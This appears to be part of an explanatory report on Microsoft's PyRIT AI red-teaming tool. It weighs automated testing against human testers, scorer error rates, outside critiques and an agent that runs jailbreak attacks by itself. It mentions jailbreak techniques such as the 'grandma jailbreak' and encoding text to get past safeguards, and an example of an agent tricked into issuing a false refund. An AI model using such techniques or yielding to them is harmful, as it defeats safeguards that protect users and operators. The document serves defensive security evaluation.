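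PyRIT 1.0.0 renamed basic concepts again, so that strategies became techniques, and removed the code that had kept older scripts working. Teams with stored results from earlier versions have to migrate them. According to a third-party wiki's *PyRIT* page, an earlier update, from version 0.12 to 0.13, changed how targets work and left the wiki's code samples from before April 2026 out of date. A team that wants to repeat an old test exactly therefore needs to record the PyRIT version, model and prompts it used.

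## What automation does and what people still do

A single command can now start thousands of PyRIT attacks and score the replies, but Microsoft has maintained since February 2024 that the tool is "not a replacement for manual red teaming". Some of its reasons appear in that month's announcement and others in two papers that Lundeen co-wrote.

### The argument, step by step

There is too much to test by hand. Microsoft wrote in the announcement that manually trying different strategies for every type of harm and input can be "exceedingly tedious and slow". Lundeen did not sign the announcement, but he co-wrote *PyRIT*, which argues similarly against relying on manual methods. Jagdagdorj, another member of the team, later said that manual testing alone can't keep up as the technology develops.

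Microsoft's team used automation for routine tasks and to find areas that deserved closer attention. According to Microsoft, a security professional supplies a first set of harmful prompts, and PyRIT uses a language model to write more. Lundeen and co-authors made automation the fourth lesson in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, arguing that it helps a team cover more of the possible risks.

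People still have to choose what to test, and they have to judge failures that are new or ambiguous. The announcement mentions only briefly that manual probing is often needed to find blind spots and that the professional stays in control of the strategy. *Lessons* makes the fuller case in its fifth lesson, on the human element.

The team concludes that automation should extend testers' work, not replace them. Only the premise about choice and judgement supports keeping people, because if software could also choose the tests and judge the replies as well as an expert, the volume of work would be a reason to automate all of it. That premise depends on what models can do, and models have improved a great deal since *Lessons* came out in January 2025.

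### What the team leaves to people

Lundeen and co-authors consider language models fairly good at recognising hate speech or sexual content, but less reliable in specialist fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Without accurate dosing information, a scorer can't detect when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A team testing for such errors needs a doctor or pharmacist, at least to write the scorer's instructions and check some of its decisions.

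They also want testers who know different languages and cultures, because what people find offensive varies from place to place. They stress emotional intelligence too, which testers need to judge how a chatbot's reply would affect someone who is grieving.

Reading harmful material all day is hard on testers. On Talk Python, Westerhoff described PyRIT as a way to reduce that burden and work faster. Reducing the burden would be a reason to automate even if the software saved no time.

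Westerhoff also explained how work moves between people and software. Testers start with a hypothesis about a new model, for instance that encoded text will get past its safeguards. PyRIT tests the hypothesis with thousands of prompts, and the results show where people should investigate further. When testers find a technique that works reliably, the team builds it into PyRIT. A tester who got the garden shop's chatbot to reveal MARIGOLD in a planting rhyme could turn that technique into a converter and then look for another.

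Red teaming keeps needing new techniques because old ones stop working. Westerhoff gave the example of the "grandma jailbreak", in which a user asks the model to play a grandmother. It was once common but now rarely succeeds.

Testers can also step into a PyRIT attack while it is running. They can take the converter's place and edit or reject each proposed message, or take the scorer's place and decide whether the attack worked. Lutz told Talk Python that the team built PyRIT for a person working alongside it, not as a benchmark that someone starts and leaves to run. The scanner that Microsoft now presents as the primary way to run assessments is closer to that kind of benchmark.

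In 2024, at least, the team still tried some multi-turn attacks by hand during six weeks of work on Microsoft's Phi-3 models, according to *PyRIT*.

### Hours instead of weeks

The best-known evidence that automation saves time comes from one exercise on a Copilot system. The team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT's scoring engine to evaluate the replies. Microsoft reported that this took "hours instead of weeks".

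The saving is plausible, since 3,000 prompts at two minutes each would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. But this is Microsoft's account of its own tool, and it includes no parallel test by hand. Microsoft also didn't report how many real failures the exercise found or missed, and a test that missed most of them would have been just as quick. *PyRIT* also gives no measured comparison for the time savings it claims.

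### What a scorer misses

The number of missed failures depends heavily on the scorer. Suppose a test produces 5,000 replies, of which 50 are real failures, and the scorer catches 90 per cent of the failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other replies.

It therefore flags 45 real failures and about 248 acceptable replies, and misses the other 5 failures. People review about 293 replies instead of 5,000, which takes 5 hours instead of 83 at a minute each.

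About 85 per cent of the flags are false alarms, although the scorer judges 95 per cent of replies correctly. Overall accuracy means little when failures are this rare, because a scorer that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Lutz told Talk Python that scoring is arguably one of the hardest problems in automated AI red teaming. He said an 80 per cent accurate scorer is "just not useful" because someone still has to look through everything by hand. The table compares the scorer above with an 80 per cent accurate one, which is assumed to judge 80 per cent of failures and 80 per cent of acceptable replies correctly.

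| Who reads first | Replies people review | Real failures among them | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 5,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Scorer that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | 293 | 45 | 5 |
| Scorer that is right 80% of the time | 1,030 | 40 | 10 |

These figures assume that the human reviewers make no mistakes. Lutz was exaggerating a little, since even the weaker scorer cuts the reading by about four-fifths. But it misses one failure in five, and a team that wanted to find those would indeed have to read the rest.

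Random spot checks are a weak remedy. In the first example, the scorer missed 5 failures among the roughly 4,700 replies it passed. People who read 300 of those replies at random would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding any of the failures. A targeted check is likely to work better because a scorer's mistakes may cluster. For example, a scorer that is bad at judging medical answers might catch every insult but miss all five wrong doses.

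PyRIT can combine several scores. For example, it can count an attack as successful only if the target didn't refuse and a second scorer found violent content. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but the test misses a real failure if either scorer is wrong.

### What a framework can't reach

CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at the limits of automation after DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Participants in a red teaming event at the conference used Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, to look for flaws in one model. Because the model's outputs vary, they had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to cause bad replies.

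There was no standard definition of a flaw, so the organisers defined one as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation. Judges assessed every report by hand through the weekend. Inspect could repeat a prompt many times, but people had to decide what the repetitions were meant to show.

CSET considered frameworks such as Inspect and PyRIT useful for tedious work within a clearly defined exercise. But users still have to decide which failures to look for, and the frameworks handle only certain kinds of input. Lundeen and his co-authors make a point similar to the first criticism. The second matters more for a team that relies on prompts alone. For instance, Microsoft's testers found an outdated FFmpeg program in a video application, a fault in ordinary software that conversation with the model might not have exposed.

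The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) looked at how well PyRIT tests agents, whose failures may not show in their replies. Suppose the garden shop lets its assistant issue refunds, and an attacker persuades it to refund an order that never existed. If the assistant replies only that it has noted the request, a scorer that reads the reply would record a failed attack even though the assistant issued the refund.

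PyRIT received high ratings in the evaluation for sending prompts, holding multi-turn conversations, scoring and keeping records. It only partly supported testing for tool misuse, because it could read what a model wrote about a tool but not observe whether the agent used it. It had no built-in way to track an agent's internal state or to test several agents working together. The Cloud Security Alliance put PyRIT's coverage at over 95 per cent for core red teaming and 40 per cent for whole agent systems. These figures are best read as rough ratings of groups of features.

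Microsoft presents the expert's control over PyRIT as a strength, but the Cloud Security Alliance calls the reliance on experts "an operational challenge". The expert has to set the objectives, keep the prompts up to date, and find attacker and scorer models that are good enough, since their quality varies. Beginners may struggle with all the options. A small company may have nobody able to direct the testing, even if it agrees that people should.

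Parts of the evaluation were out of date when it appeared in June 2026. Its examples use orchestrators, which PyRIT had already renamed, and it says PyRIT has no official curated library of attack patterns, although the tool includes ready-made sets of test prompts. Seeing what an agent actually does is a more fundamental difficulty, because it requires access to the agent's tools or logs.

### When an agent runs the attacks

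Other critics think PyRIT leaves people too much to do. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) argue that testers spend more time building attacks out of software components than probing their targets. All three work at the security company Dreadnode. Dheekonda was one of PyRIT's engineers at Microsoft and, like Lundeen, co-authored both team papers.

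Their alternative is an AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. The operator names a target and a goal, and the agent chooses an attack, writes the code, runs it and sorts the results by severity. The operator can then ask it to try something else. The agent can use more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, including some of PyRIT's converters.

Dheekonda and colleagues tested the agent on Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, with 68 harmful goals. The agent ran 674 attacks, involving 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. They report a success rate of about 85 per cent.

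That rate matches the 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones. The other 253 attacks ended in refusals. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings must have come from refusals, and exactly 152 findings were rated low in severity. The success rate is 59.5 per cent counting only full jailbreaks and 62.5 per cent counting partial ones as well.

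Even the lower figure is a poor result for Llama Scout, but it is weak evidence that the agent tests as well as an expert. Llama Scout seems to have been an easy target. By the paper's measure, attacks that refined their own prompts but added no further disguise, such as encoding or translation, succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of strategy with human experts' choices.

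They do cite *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), an earlier study that Pearce and Landers co-wrote. It covered 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, and found success rates of 69.5 per cent for automated approaches and 47.6 per cent for manual ones. This is better evidence for automating the attacks themselves, though the people who chose to automate may have been more skilled. Because the challenges had definite solutions, the study also avoided much of the difficulty of judging whether a reply is harmful.

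The agent chooses an attack method, combines it with converters, writes the code and drafts a report, all of which PyRIT leaves to its users. In 2024 Microsoft said the security professional was "always in control of the strategy and execution". In Dreadnode's system, the agent handles execution and makes many of the tactical choices.

People still decide what to probe, what the findings mean and how much risk to accept. Dheekonda and colleagues also want people to check the scores, because automated judges can overstate severity or count a partial answer as a full jailbreak. When a reviewer corrects a finding, their software recalculates the totals.

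Faster attacks can make that review the slowest part of the job. Checking all 573 findings at one minute each would take about nine and a half hours, three times as long as the test. An organisation that skips the review can finish in an afternoon, but then relies on the judge model for its results.

### Where Microsoft now draws the line

Microsoft has also automated more of the work. Its AI Red Teaming Agent, the commercial service built on PyRIT, scans for content safety problems and produces a scorecard to help customers decide whether a system is ready for release. When it launched in April 2025, it focused on single-message attacks. Microsoft said the most effective approaches it had seen used automated tools to find possible risks and expert teams to analyse them.

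That advice was for customers, many of whom may not have such experts. Microsoft cited a survey by MIT Technology Review Insights in which 54 per cent of businesses evaluated generative AI models by hand, while 26 per cent had at least begun to automate the work. For a company with no red team, an automated scan could be an improvement even if no expert reviews it.

In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) added a no-code version so that non-technical staff can run quick tests. It also extended the service to agents. One test checks whether an agent takes prohibited actions, such as changing a password without approval. The service drafts a list of forbidden and high-risk actions, but a person has to confirm it before the test runs and can change it to fit the organisation's rules.

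This step keeps a person in charge of defining failure, a decision CSET said a framework can't make. It helps less if that person approves the draft without reading it closely. A useful list for the garden shop would have to state the largest refund the assistant may issue, which only the shop knows.

The service checks an agent's tool calls as well as its replies, which covers part of a gap in PyRIT that the Cloud Security Alliance later described. But some of its tests use simulated tools and invented data, and a real system may behave differently. When looking for leaks, the service flags anything in the format of sensitive data, whether real or made up. A person then has to check whether an account number in a reply belongs to a real customer.

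Microsoft's own red team sought more people while customers got more automation. On 27 July 2026, Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance, saying that no single internal team has all the technical, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing requires. Part of the programme funds 18 university labs on six continents. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 for its work on the longer-term risks of highly capable AI. The gifts are unrestricted, so they support independent research and don't pay for tests of Microsoft's products.

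The other part recruits specialists to join red teaming directly where Microsoft's staff lack knowledge of a language, culture, technical field or type of attack. Siva Kumar wrote that outside expertise is now "essential" in many cases.
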